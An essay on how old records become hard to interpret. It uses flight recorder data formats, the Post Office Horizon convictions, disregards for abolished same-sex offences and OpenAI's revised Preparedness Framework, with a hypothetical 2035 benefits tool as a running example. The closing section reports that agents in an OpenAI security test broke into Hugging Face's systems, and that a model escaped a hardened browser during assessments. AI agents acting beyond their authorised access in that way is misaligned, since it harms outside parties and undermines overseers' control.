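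The electronic format is called Flight Recorder Electronic Documentation, or FRED. ARINC's *647A-2 Flight Recorder Electronic Documentation (FRED)* (2025) replaced ARINC's *647A-1 Flight Recorder Electronic Documentation (FRED)* (2009) and defines the content and format of files that manufacturers, airlines and government agencies can exchange. A common format makes a missing formula easier to spot, but a formula that is included may still be wrong. The BEA went further and recommended that regulators require the layout to be stored on the recorder itself, so that whoever recovered the data would also have the information needed to decode it.

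The benefits agency of 2035 could copy most of this, but it would also need to keep old versions of its documents. Aviation rules emphasize the latest documents because investigators usually want to read data from the last flight. A reviewer in 2050 needs the description of `lantern` from February 2035, even if newer ones have replaced it. The CAA's rules for read-out centres are a better model here, because they call for version control of layouts and require every read-out report to name the version that the centre used.

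### Testing the decoding while the aircraft still flies

Regulators also require airlines to read their recorders when nothing has gone wrong. ICAO's 2001 edition recommended an annual inspection that converts data from a complete flight into engineering units. In the UK, the inspection interval for aircraft under the retained EU regulation now ranges from three months for magnetic-wire recorders to up to two years for solid-state ones.

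The CAA describes a useful test in which the airline chooses an ordinary flight that exercises as many parameters as practical. The crew write down details such as the altitude they reached, their power settings and the warnings they tested. A read-out centre then uses the layout to decode the recording, and the airline compares the result with the crew's notes.

Storage alone can't provide this comparison, because an airline could perfectly preserve a wrong formula. While the aircraft is flying, the pilots' instruments give a second reading of much of what the recorder stores. The airline with the hot engines used those readings to trace its error. After a crash, they may be gone. In a 2001 case, an airline had modified its recording system and could not supply a reliable list of the changes. Investigators spent several months validating the essential parameters, using tests on similar aircraft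 from the same fleet.

Engineers can make the comparison more exact on the ground. In one example from the BEA, they used a measuring instrument to set an aileron, a hinged surface on the wing, to −15 degrees. The recorded position decoded as −13.4 degrees, within the permitted difference of two degrees. None of the 20 airlines in the survey calibrated the whole chain from sensor to recorder in this way, although the CAA says that modern digital systems normally don't need it.

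A test also shows whether anyone can find the documents. The BEA thought the airline with the absent employee had never discovered its problem because nobody was really analyzing its flights.

But a test covers only what the testers check. Two days before an incident in 2002, a contractor checked one recorder using about an hour of data, but the check did not include six parameters that turned out to be invalid. An engine fire warning will not appear in the data from a normal flight, so someone has to trigger it to test it. According to the CAA, some airlines have taken the arrival of a read-out report as proof that the recorder works, even when the report was incomplete or pointed to faults.

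The benefits agency could test `lantern` while it is still running. Staff could submit one invented claim with a correct address and one with a false address, then disconnect the outside database and submit a third. If they stored the three results with the log, a reviewer could see whether `04` meant a mismatch or a failed lookup. The NTSB asked for similar reference data for parameters that no simple formula fits, with known physical values listed beside the raw numbers the recorder stored for them.

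### When a tool changes but keeps its name

A sensor's reading has a correct conversion formula even if everyone has lost it. A foot is the same length in every data layout, and engineers can sometimes recover a formula from a sister aircraft or from a moment when they know the true value. Sensors drift and airlines reprogram acquisition units, but a corrected altitude figure should still match the aircraft's actual altitude.

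`lantern` might have no such fixed point. In March 2035 its developers could start accepting near matches between two spellings of an address, or connect it to a different database, without changing the name `lantern.verify` or the code `04`. Entries from February and April would then look identical but record the results of different checks. Even a versioned schema, a numbered description of a tool's inputs and outputs, might not show the change, since the form of the inputs and outputs would be the same. The reviewer could not determine what an entry meant by running a preserved copy of the program in 2050 if the database it consulted had changed.

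The agency would therefore have to repeat its three test claims after every known change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones. If it ran them only once, the reviewer would learn what `04` meant on the day of the test, but the code may have had a different meaning on the day of the refusal.

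## How genuine Post Office Horizon records were misread

A computer system called Horizon produced the accounts of Britain's post office branches in pounds and pence, so they seemed to need no decoding, unlike the raw numbers from a flight recorder. When the accounts showed that money was missing, the Post Office usually blamed the subpostmaster, the person who ran the branch under contract. But faults in Horizon could also make money appear to be missing. Fujitsu, which operated the system, had recorded many of these faults, but the subpostmasters affected did not have those records.

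### How a shortfall became a conviction

The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000 and moved to an online version in 2010. Nearly 600 subpostmasters later sued over the shortfalls. *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), the High Court judge's ruling in that case, describes how the system worked and how it failed.

Branches balanced their books every four or five weeks. Horizon started from the cash and stock in the branch at the beginning of the period, added what came in and subtracted what went out to get what should be left. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the contract required the subpostmaster to make up the difference, either at once or, if the Post Office agreed, through deductions from pay over 12 months.

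A shortfall is the difference between the cash Horizon says a branch should have and the cash counted there, so it can mean that cash is missing or that Horizon's figure is too high. Suppose a branch receives £1,000 in cash and the software records the delivery twice. The subpostmaster counts every note correctly and is still £1,000 short, as if someone had taken £1,000 from the till.

Some people paid, and others lost their contracts. Around 1,000 were prosecuted for crimes such as theft, fraud and false accounting. Only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, and about 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, a news report on the public inquiry's first findings.

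The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on a single day in April 2021, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *39 Convictions Quashed in Post Office Cases*. Parliament then overturned most of the rest with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. By October 2025 officials had identified 611 people with at least one conviction quashed by the Act, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026), a summary of ministerial correspondence. The Department of Justice (Northern Ireland)'s *Post Office (Horizon system) Offences Act 2024* (2024) reports that Northern Ireland had identified another 12 people by September 2024. Scotland passed its own Act, and the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* counts 64 quashed convictions by February 2026. These figures add up to more than 700, not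 counting any other convictions that courts have overturned.

The 2024 Act applies to whole categories of case. *Post Office Horizon System Offences Act 2024*, Caithness Business' repost of the government's open letter, lists the main tests, which include the type of offence, its date (between 1996 and 2018) and whether the branch used Horizon. Clearing subpostmasters this way was much faster than hearing hundreds of appeals, because nobody had to reread each branch's transactions, but it doesn't establish what caused the shortfall at any particular branch.

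Even this method needs some records. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) says that officials began with 944 records of people who might have been convicted, but 40 contained too little information to trace a conviction. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that another 174 people have not answered the ministry's letters. A lawyer for claimants attributes their silence to trauma, fear and mistrust. The problem may also predate Horizon. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon, including Capture, which dates from 1992.

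### Two records of one bill payment

The Post Office could look up a transaction in two places. Its staff normally used management data, which they viewed through a system called Credence. Fujitsu also kept audit data in a separate store, and the Post Office had to request extracts from it. Fraser called the audit data the best evidence and found that the Post Office had failed to consult or provide it in disputes where it should have. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and some Post Office documents suggest that the cost discouraged requests, but Fraser did not accept this as an excuse.

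In 2011 the accountants Ernst & Young found that outside developers could put their own uncontrolled changes into Credence's software and data. Some users, including ones with generic accounts, could change reports without a documented request, a test or anyone's approval. Credence's timestamps also differed from Fujitsu's by an hour. These weaknesses made Credence a poor basis for an accusation, though they don't prove that anyone falsified a report.

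A small dispute at the Lepton branch in October 2012 shows how much the choice of record could matter. A customer paid a British Telecom bill of £76.09 by withdrawing £80 from a bank account, and received £3.91 in change. Credence also showed a reversal, which cancelled the bill payment and treated the £76.09 as cash that had gone back out of the till. A reader could explain those entries in two ways:

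| What the records showed | If the subpostmaster was dishonest | If he was honest |
|---|---|---|
| A bill payment, a withdrawal and change | He served the customer normally | He served the customer normally |
| A reversal of the bill payment | He cancelled the payment and kept £76.09 | He did not make this entry |
| A demand for £76.09, which he paid | He returned what he had taken | He paid money he did not owe |

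The subpostmaster paid the demand but denied making the reversal. He hired a forensic accountant because he thought his reputation was at stake. A Fujitsu engineer then examined the audit data and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Fraser noted that if he had paid and said nothing more, the Post Office would have kept the money and nobody would have written the report that exposed the error.

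Readers should also have questioned the times. The Post Office's report, as quoted in the judgment, puts the reversal at 10:37, before the 10:42 payment it reversed.

### Whose name was on the entry

Fujitsu staff could reach branch accounts from outside the branch, which the litigation called remote access. *Witness Statement of Torstein Olav Godeseth*, a draft by Horizon's chief architect, names "balancing transactions" as one form of it. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of this access from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have disclosed it fully even to the Post Office. The Post Office had therefore made public statements that turned out to be misleading. The evidence of Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon in its early years, led to the correct account.

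The user name on a transaction shows which account the software recorded for it. It identifies a person only if nobody else can write under that account, so remote access makes it weaker evidence of who acted. If an engineer inserted a reversal under a subpostmaster's user name, the subpostmaster would appear to a later reader to have reversed a payment, and a denial would look like a lie. To tell an engineer's reversal from a subpostmaster's, the reader would need a separate record of what the engineers did, with times that could be matched to the branch's transactions.

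### What the error log could tell a reader

Fujitsu's staff recorded faults in Known Error Logs (KELs), which described problems and how to deal with them, and in PEAKs, which tracked individual incidents. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' computer expert, went through these records and identified numerous bugs. By the end of the trial the Post Office could no longer deny that many existed, though the two sides still disagreed about their effects. Even the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, accepted 11. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee had written that one fault had "been around for years".

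The Dalmellington bug, named after a branch, had probably been in Horizon since 2010, but Fujitsu didn't discover it until 2015. It appears to have affected only outreach branches, a small part of the network. If a subpostmaster at an outreach branch had reported an unexplained shortfall in 2012, a reader without the error log might well have concluded that the subpostmaster had lost the money, stolen it or made a mistake. A reader in 2016 who had the log could compare the same entries with the bug's known symptoms and might find that no money had gone missing.

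The log could also mislead. Fraser found that Fujitsu regularly recorded "user error" as a catch-all and left others to rule it out, which suited Fujitsu because it was investigating its own system. Some PEAKs included a statement that user error could not be the cause but ended with a misleading closure code. In others, engineers or Post Office auditors had seen a fault happen, but the people completing the record ignored them. The number of entries marked "user error" is therefore a poor measure of how often subpostmasters made mistakes.

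Worden tried to avoid judging incidents one by one. He calculated that a hypothetical bug had about two chances in a million of affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month. He concluded that Horizon would need some 50,000 serious bugs for the claimants to be right, and that no commercial system could go live with that many.

The calculation assumed that bugs affected branches at random and that the claimants were a random sample of subpostmasters. Fraser rejected both assumptions. The Dalmellington bug affected outreach branches, and another bug affected only foreign exchange transactions, so a branch's risk depended on the kind of business it did. The claimants already had unexplained shortfalls. Worden's method also implied that the Dalmellington bug was overwhelmingly unlikely to have affected any claimant between 2010 and 2015, although the bug did affect branch accounts in those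 years.

A reviewer looking at an actual shortfall needs to know how likely a bug is compared with the other explanations. The underlying mistake is to ask instead how often a bug affects a branch picked at random. Theft is also rare in a typical branch in a typical month, so the rarity of bugs doesn't make theft the more likely explanation. Fraser examined one branch over one period, looked for evidence that a particular bug existed, and then decided what had probably caused the discrepancy.

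Worden had also argued that money which disappears in one place has to reappear somewhere else. One place it could have reappeared was a suspense account where the Post Office held unmatched sums. When the Post Office could not work out where those sums belonged, it credited them to its own profits. Second Sight, a firm that had investigated Horizon earlier, pointed this out in a report that Worden read, but he overlooked that point.

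### The presumption that the computer was right

The law made the missing records matter more. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed courts to admit a computer-produced document only with proof that the computer had been working properly. Computer Weekly reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was explicit evidence otherwise. According to a UK government press release, this rebuttable presumption has applied in England and Wales since section 69 was repealed in 2000, the year Horizon reached every branch.

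"Rebuttable" means a defendant can challenge the presumption with evidence of a fault. For Horizon, much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's KELs and PEAKs. A subpostmaster knew the figures were wrong but saw only one small part of the system and could not show that other branches had the same problem. The academic project Probable Futures argues that because subpostmasters could not rebut the presumption, the burden of proof should shift to prosecutors and software developers, who would have to show that a system is reliable.

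In January 2025 the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) opened a call for evidence on the presumption. Justice minister Sarah Sackman warned at the time against "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The call has closed, but abolishing the presumption would take legislation or a new court ruling.

Shifting the burden would help most where a supplier already knows about a fault, because the prosecution would have to ask, and less where nobody has found the bug. In 2012, for example, Fujitsu could have sincerely certified that it knew of no fault like the Dalmellington bug.

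### What people withheld and what nobody knew

People at the Post Office and Fujitsu had some of this information and chose not to pass it on, so lost context explains only part of what happened. The Court of Appeal called the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure so egregious that the prosecutions were an affront to the court's conscience. Fujitsu staff discussed in writing whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about faults.

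Some witnesses offered the missing context in person, but the Post Office dismissed their accounts. Mr Latif, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others, testified that he had followed the routine steps to move £2,000 between two terminals and that the sum had disappeared from Horizon. The Post Office replied that this could not have happened if he had followed the procedure. Fraser believed Latif and noted how closely his account resembled the Dalmellington bug.

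The public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams should eventually give a fuller account of who knew what. In July 2025 it published the first volume of its final report, on the human impact of the scandal and on compensation. According to City AM, it concluded that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs, that Post Office officials should have known, and that managers at both organisations maintained a fiction that the data were accurate. The inquiry has not yet published its history of Horizon. Williams (2026) said in July 2026, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away. He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a right to respond first.

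If Fujitsu had stored its error log beside the transaction log and made both available, subpostmasters and their lawyers could have matched shortfalls to recorded faults and used those faults to challenge the presumption. Prosecutors would have found it much harder to claim that only theft or carelessness could explain a loss. After 2015, a reviewer could have checked every outreach branch for signs of the Dalmellington bug.

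Before 2015 the combined record would have contained nothing about Dalmellington, and some of its entries would still have wrongly attributed problems to users. It would have shown transactions that engineers had inserted only if Fujitsu had added a log of their work. It would also have helped little if the Post Office alone controlled access, because the Post Office often failed to consult the audit data it could already request.

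The benefits agency of 2035 should therefore keep a fault log for `lantern` and give a copy to an outside body. For each fault, the log should list the dates and software versions affected and the date someone found it. Then, if engineers discover in 2037 that `lantern` had been rejecting valid addresses for three years, the agency can attach that fact to the refusal of February 2035. The log should also distinguish "the claimant gave a wrong address" from "we found no fault in the software", because Fujitsu's staff too often treated finding no fault in Horizon as proof that the subpostmaster had made a mistake. The agency should record who else could write entries under the name `elig-4`.

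## Reviewing old convictions for offences since abolished

The subpostmasters were convicted of offences that still exist, so a reviewer has to ask whether they did what the court said. Men convicted by English courts of having sex with other men had often done so, but Parliament later abolished those offences. Since October 2012, people with such convictions have been able to ask the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, to disregard them. To decide, its staff reread old police and court files for facts that the original court often had no reason to establish.

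### The scheme, its widening and the pardons

At first, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 covered two offences and their earlier versions. One was buggery, which the courts defined as anal sex with a man or a woman, or sex with an animal. The other was gross indecency between men, an offence created in 1885 that covered other sexual acts. The Home Secretary had to decide whether it appeared that the other person had consented and was 16 or over, and that the act would not now be the offence of sexual activity in a public lavatory.

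According to the Home Office's guidance for caseworkers, *Disregards and pardons scheme* (2023), the law treats a successful applicant as if the offence had never occurred, and they need not mention it to a court or an employer. The police, courts and other bodies named in the rules delete their records of the conviction, or annotate them if deletion is impossible. The same applies to cautions.

The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 replaced the list of offences with a general description. Since 13 June 2023, the scheme has covered any abolished offence where the conduct was sexual activity between people of the same sex, including women. Sexual activity here includes affectionate behaviour typical of a couple.

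The Policing and Crime Act 2017 added pardons. A living person receives one automatically with a disregard, which depends on what an official can establish about the case. Someone who has died is pardoned by the Act itself if the facts meet its conditions. No official examines the case, so the pardon applies even if nobody can now find out what happened. *Buggery and Parliament, 1533-2017* (Johnson, 2019) reports that the government refused to pardon the living in the same way. A minister argued that tying their pardons to disregards reduced the risk of people claiming to be cleared of things that are still crimes.

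Even the old law was hard to reconstruct. The government could not identify all the statutes under which the army had convicted soldiers before 1881, so the 2017 pardons left those soldiers out. Later amendments extended the pardons to convictions under the old Mutiny Acts and Articles of War, the military codes that governed those trials.

### What the caseworker has to decide

The guidance now sets four conditions:

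1. The conduct was sexual activity between people of the same sex.
2. Anyone else involved was 16 or over, whatever the age of consent was then.
3. Parliament has repealed or abolished the offence.
4. The same activity in the same circumstances would not be an offence on the day of the decision.

A lawyer can check the third condition without opening the file, but the others depend on what people did. Consent is no longer a separate condition, but the fourth condition covers it because sex without consent is a crime today. Sexual activity in a public lavatory is also a crime today, regardless of who takes part.

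The caseworker judges the conduct by the law in force when they make their decision, and none of the conditions concerns whether the court applied the law of its time correctly. In its latest statistics, the Home Office renamed the refusal reason "considered criminal offence today" to "considered criminal offence at point of decision", because the law could change between a decision and the publication of the figures.

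The age condition also applies a modern rule to old conduct. Johnson notes that some people may find this a problem, since the minimum age for lawful sex was sometimes lower when the act took place. The threshold varies within the United Kingdom, and nidirect's *Pardons and disregards for homosexual offences* gives it as 17 for Northern Ireland's separate scheme. A file that describes the other person only as "a youth" may not show whether the age condition is met under either scheme.

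### One entry and several possible acts

Suppose a court register from 1961 contains this entry: "Buggery. Pleaded guilty. Eighteen months." The defendant may have had consensual sex at home with another man, both in their thirties, and been reported by a neighbour, or he may have forced himself on a man who refused. The first act is lawful today and the second is rape, but either could have led to a conviction recorded in the same words. The sentence's length might be a clue, though judges in 1961 could also be harsh to consenting men.

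As Johnson explains, consent was no defence then, and the law did not classify forced anal sex as rape until 1994. Parliament had simplified the proof of buggery in 1828, so the prosecution only had to prove penetration. Gross indecency was an offence "in public or private", so location did not affect guilt either.

The entry doesn't establish that the other person was a man. Buggery with a woman was also a crime, and remained one after Parliament partly legalised sex between men in 1967. Many readers today would assume the other person was a man, and Johnson shows that by 2003 legislators often described buggery as an offence between men only. This semantic drift affects the result, because if the other person was a woman, the conviction now falls outside the scheme, even if she consented.

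From 1967, sex between two consenting men aged 21 or over was no longer an offence if it took place in private. Prosecutors therefore had more reason to record consent, age and place, but they did not always do so in enough detail for a modern caseworker. They could show that the new exception did not apply by proving that one man was under 21, whereas the caseworker needs to know whether he was at least 16. Some files may give his exact age, particularly as the maximum sentence in some cases depended on whether he was under 16.

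A fuller file can also mislead, because the old law could affect what witnesses said as well as what clerks wrote down. Before 1967 a man who had consented was usually guilty as well, so he had a reason to tell the police that the other man had forced him. A statement in the 1961 file that he was unwilling may be true, or he may have made it to avoid prosecution.

### The evidence a caseworker may use

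Under section 94 of the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, the Home Secretary must consider any evidence the applicant sends and any available, relevant records of the investigation and court proceedings. The caseworker first asks ACRO, the police's criminal records office, to search the Police National Computer and old microfiche, then asks the local police force and the court for their records. A caution never went to court, so only the police can have a record of it.

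In military cases, the Ministry of Defence collects the records and makes a first assessment because its staff know service law. They provide some of the context needed to interpret the records, which a Home Office caseworker would lack.

A witness statement or police report might therefore fill a gap in the court register. The applicant's own account might too, but the Act forbids an oral hearing, so the caseworker cannot question the applicant in person. This is a limitation because the applicant may be the only living person who knows what happened, and also has the most to gain from a particular answer. The guidance doesn't specify how much weight to give an applicant's unsupported word.

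It does tell caseworkers that a file that doesn't record age or consent need not lead to refusal. They must look at everything available and decide whether the conditions appear to be met. This is more flexible than returning "undecidable" whenever a field is missing, but two careful caseworkers could reach different answers from the same file.

If no record of the conviction can be found anywhere, the caseworker cannot make such a judgement under the guidance and must refuse the application, because there is nothing to delete or annotate. An employer searching the same archives is unlikely to find the conviction either, so the practical harm may be small, but the applicant still gets no disregard and therefore no pardon.

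An applicant can ask the Home Office to reconsider and can send new evidence. An appeal to the High Court is narrower, since the judge may use only the evidence the Home Secretary had. The Home Office's published figures show no successful appeals. Public Law Project's *PLP raises concerns on disregard scheme for historic consensual gay sex offences* found that nobody refused by June 2016 had appealed.

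### Applications, grants and refusals

The table combines three Home Office releases. The first column comes from *Disregard process for convictions for decriminalised sexual offences (consensual gay sex)* (2022). The second adds up figures from *Historical same-sex sexual conviction disregards and pardons, June 2023 to March 2025* (2025) and its successor for April 2025 to March 2026 (2026). The successor also revised the figures for the year before. Every row except the first counts convictions and cautions, since some people applied about more than one.

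| | October 2012 to October 2022 | June 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 522 | 94 |
| Convictions and cautions considered | 785 | 174 |
| Granted | 208 | 76 |
| Refused | 568 | 88 |
| Refused: outside the scope of the law | 402 | 7 |
| Refused: still an offence | 103 (public lavatory only) | 42 |
| Refused: no police or court record found | 33 | 27 |
| Refused: no consent | 20 | 4 |
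| Refused: other person under 16 | 9 | 8 |
| Refused: other reasons | 1 | 0 |

A few cases were still undecided at the end of each period. Between the two periods, the Home Office received another nine applications, and three succeeded.

The Home Office warns against comparing the old scheme directly with the new one. Still, most refusals in the first decade were because of the scheme's rules, with 402 of 568 convictions outside its scope. Since the scheme was widened, missing records have accounted for 27 of 88 refusals, or nearly a third. Applications from the latest year led to only two such refusals, compared with 13 the year before, but the numbers are too small to show that searches have improved.

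Military offences made up 70 of the 76 grants since June 2023, compared with 12 of 208 under the old scheme. The wider definition may explain much of the increase. Johnson notes that the army and air force could prosecute sex between men under general disciplinary provisions, so the name of the offence on a service record might not mention sex.

The figures don't show what happened to the missing files. Police or courts may have destroyed them under ordinary retention rules, lost them, or stored them under a misspelled name. The Home Office also doesn't publish how many files were found but incomplete, or how caseworkers decided those cases. The refusals for lack of consent are ambiguous too. The reason given in the latest release is that the requirements on consent "did not appear to be met", which could mean that a file contained evidence of force or that it contained too little evidence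 of agreement.

Those who applied may also be unrepresentative of people with these convictions. While preparing the scheme, the government estimated that the Police National Computer held about 12,000 relevant convictions. Some people may never have applied because they did not want to describe the events again or expected the papers to be gone.

### Ireland's answer to missing files

Ireland, which decriminalised sex between men in 1993, has considered accepting evidence from applicants when the state has none. A government working group noted the 33 refusals in England and Wales for lack of records and suggested that an applicant in that position could make a formal statement, such as an affidavit (The Irish Times, *‘Disregard’ for convictions of sex between men to include arrests and charges*, 2023).

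In a consultation, 51% of respondents supported this and 47% opposed it. The main worry was that a sworn statement would be burdensome and make people relive what had happened. The group replied that without such statements it might be impossible to help people whose files had disappeared. Some people could make false statements, but a person with no recorded conviction seems to have little to gain by inventing one.

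The group also wanted officials to annotate the surviving records to say that the conduct was no longer an offence. GCN's *Scheme to disregard historic convictions for same-sex activity in Ireland becomes law* reports that the Irish parliament passed legislation in 2026 based on the group's recommendations, and that families of men who have died may also benefit. The scheme still needed the president's signature and a minister's order before it could begin.

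Deleting a record protects the person from careless or hostile readers, but it also removes evidence that a historian, or a reviewer applying a still later law, might need. Annotating the record keeps that evidence but leaves the risk that someone will misuse it.

### Facts that later norms make relevant

People usually record the facts that their own norms make relevant. A later norm may depend on facts that nobody wrote down, and preserving the record more carefully cannot recover them. But some records also include facts that were irrelevant under the norms of the time. The 103 refusals over public lavatories suggest that many files gave the place, even though it made no difference to guilt under the law on gross indecency before 1967. The police presumably wrote down where they had made an arrest.

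The benefits agency's entry from 2035 has the same weakness. `human check: skipped` shows that no person reviewed the refusal, but not whether the claimant asked for a human review. If no rule in 2035 gave such a request any effect, there was no reason to record it. A law in 2050 might reopen only the cases in which a claimant asked for a human review and did not get one. A reviewer who understood every field in the entry would still be unable to tell whether the new law covered the case.

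The obvious remedy is to record more than current rules require. For text, storage is a smaller problem than the time staff would spend collecting facts that might never matter. Fifty extra kilobytes for each of a million claims comes to 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Call recordings and scanned documents would take far more space.

The loss of privacy is the more serious drawback, as the old convictions show. A 1961 police file that recorded both men's names, ages and consent would help a caseworker today, but in 1961 it would have helped the police prosecute the second man. People who keep extra facts in the hope that later readers will be fairer can't be sure they will be. Parliament has tried to limit what the state keeps, and the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which created the disregard scheme, opens with rules on destroying fingerprints and DNA profiles.

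Keeping material the agency already has therefore seems better than questioning claimants about everything a later law might make relevant. The agency could store the claimant's original letter as well as the codes that staff or software derived from it, since the letter might contain the request for a human. An outside body could hold the letters under seal, with a fixed date for deciding whether to destroy them.

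The agency could also look at what reformers are already arguing about. In 1957 a government committee recommended legalising private sex between consenting men aged 21 or over, ten years before Parliament did so. A court clerk in 1961 could therefore have guessed that consent, age and privacy might one day matter. The agency can make similar guesses from the public disputes of 2035, although it will miss any objection that nobody has yet raised.

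## AI companies' changing rules and unseen instructions, 2023 to 2026

AI companies rewrote many of their rules between 2023 and 2026, often without changing the terms they used, so a reader can easily apply the wrong version to a record that is only two years old. English law on sex between men took decades to change, and a caseworker who opens a file from 1961 expects old rules to apply. AI companies also gave their models instructions that users never saw.

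### What OpenAI meant by "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to release a Critical model if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which is what it decided about Astra. That version replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in April 2025. The 2023 version allowed OpenAI to release only models that scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and to continue developing only those that scored High or lower. A reviewer who looked up "Critical" in the 2023 version would probably conclude that OpenAI had broken its own rules.

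The two versions rate different things. In 2023 OpenAI used four levels, from Low to Critical, and planned to score models both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model that scored High before safeguards and Medium after them. In 2025 it dropped Low and Medium, which it said had played no operational part, and kept High and Critical to rate what a model can do. It now judges safeguards separately, so adding them no longer lowers the rating. Nobody can translate Astra's "Critical" into the old scale, because the old release rule depends on a score after safeguards, which the new framework doesn't have.

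OpenAI also changed the thresholds, some of which are paraphrased in the table. An exploit is a way of attacking a flaw in software, and a zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
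| Cybersecurity, Critical (one of two routes) | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects | Develops them in many hardened critical systems |
| Biology, High | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or someone with basic training create any threat | Helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| AI research, High | Does open-ended machine-learning work on production code | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 |

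The change from "all software projects" to "many" critical systems made it easier for a model to reach Critical through software exploits. But OpenAI left part of the old explanation beside the new threshold, including a warning about exploits for "all software". A reader who quoted the explanation instead of the threshold would apply the 2023 meaning to the 2025 threshold. In biology, the ability to help anyone create a known threat made a model Critical under the first version, but that ability alone makes it High under the second.

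Two of the newer definitions depend on facts that OpenAI did not include in them. A reviewer in 2050 has to know what a novice could achieve with the tools of 2021 to apply the biology threshold, and needs some idea of how productive OpenAI's staff were in 2024 to apply the one for AI research. OpenAI's staff in 2025 knew from experience how large the jump from the o1 model to o3 was, and the company's example of Critical in the AI research category is a jump of that size made in about four weeks and repeated for several months.

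OpenAI's framework had four levels for persuasion in 2023, but OpenAI removed the category in 2025. It decided that persuasion did not meet the new criteria for severe harm and that it would deal with it elsewhere, partly through its rules for model behaviour. A missing persuasion rating for a 2026 model therefore does not mean that the model scored low.

### A rule that was about to change again

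Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. A few weeks earlier, agents running one of OpenAI's security tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in response. It then continued with smaller runs under stricter controls and restarted a large one on 28 August. OpenAI promised to "evolve" its safety framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*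 (2026), dated 18 August. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used the stronger verb "rewrite". When OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that Astra was Critical, it still applied the 2025 thresholds.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule about halting depends on when it had specified a Critical standard and on whether a small training run counts as further development. OpenAI described its new controls in public but did not say when they first amounted to such a standard. It may have settled the matter in internal documents, but after only a few weeks, the question already looks impossible to answer from the public posts alone.

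The meaning of "threshold" may also change soon. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared industry thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A future "first threshold" might then have little to do with whether a model can help someone attack a computer.

### "High" as a precaution and "High" as a finding

Even a reader with the right version of the rules may not know how much evidence lies behind a rating. In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no definitive evidence that the model, which writes software, had reached the threshold. OpenAI explained its decision in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its published report on the model's tests and safeguards.

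OpenAI reasoned that every past cyberattack that did severe harm had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack and working consistently. It had a test for each skill, but the tests were easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated network lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. OpenAI could therefore rule out High for a model that failed any test, but couldn't confirm it for one that passed all three. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI applied the safeguards as a precaution.

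OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more simply in a post on X, calling the model the company's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). A historian who had only the post would record a finding that OpenAI had not made.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it was. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the test material had been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two new flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system. These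 results are much better evidence than a pass on three tests that OpenAI considered too easy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses both meanings of "High" for biology. It states in one summary that Astra "reaches" High, but a few paragraphs later it describes the rating as a precaution that further laboratory studies might overturn.

A test score can depend heavily on how a company chooses to count refusals. On one biology test, which used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But Astra had refused many of the questions. OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that it doesn't underestimate a model that knows an answer and withholds it, and counting them this way raised the score to 90%. Someone who later finds the 63% without that explanation could reasonably think OpenAI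 had misread its own test.

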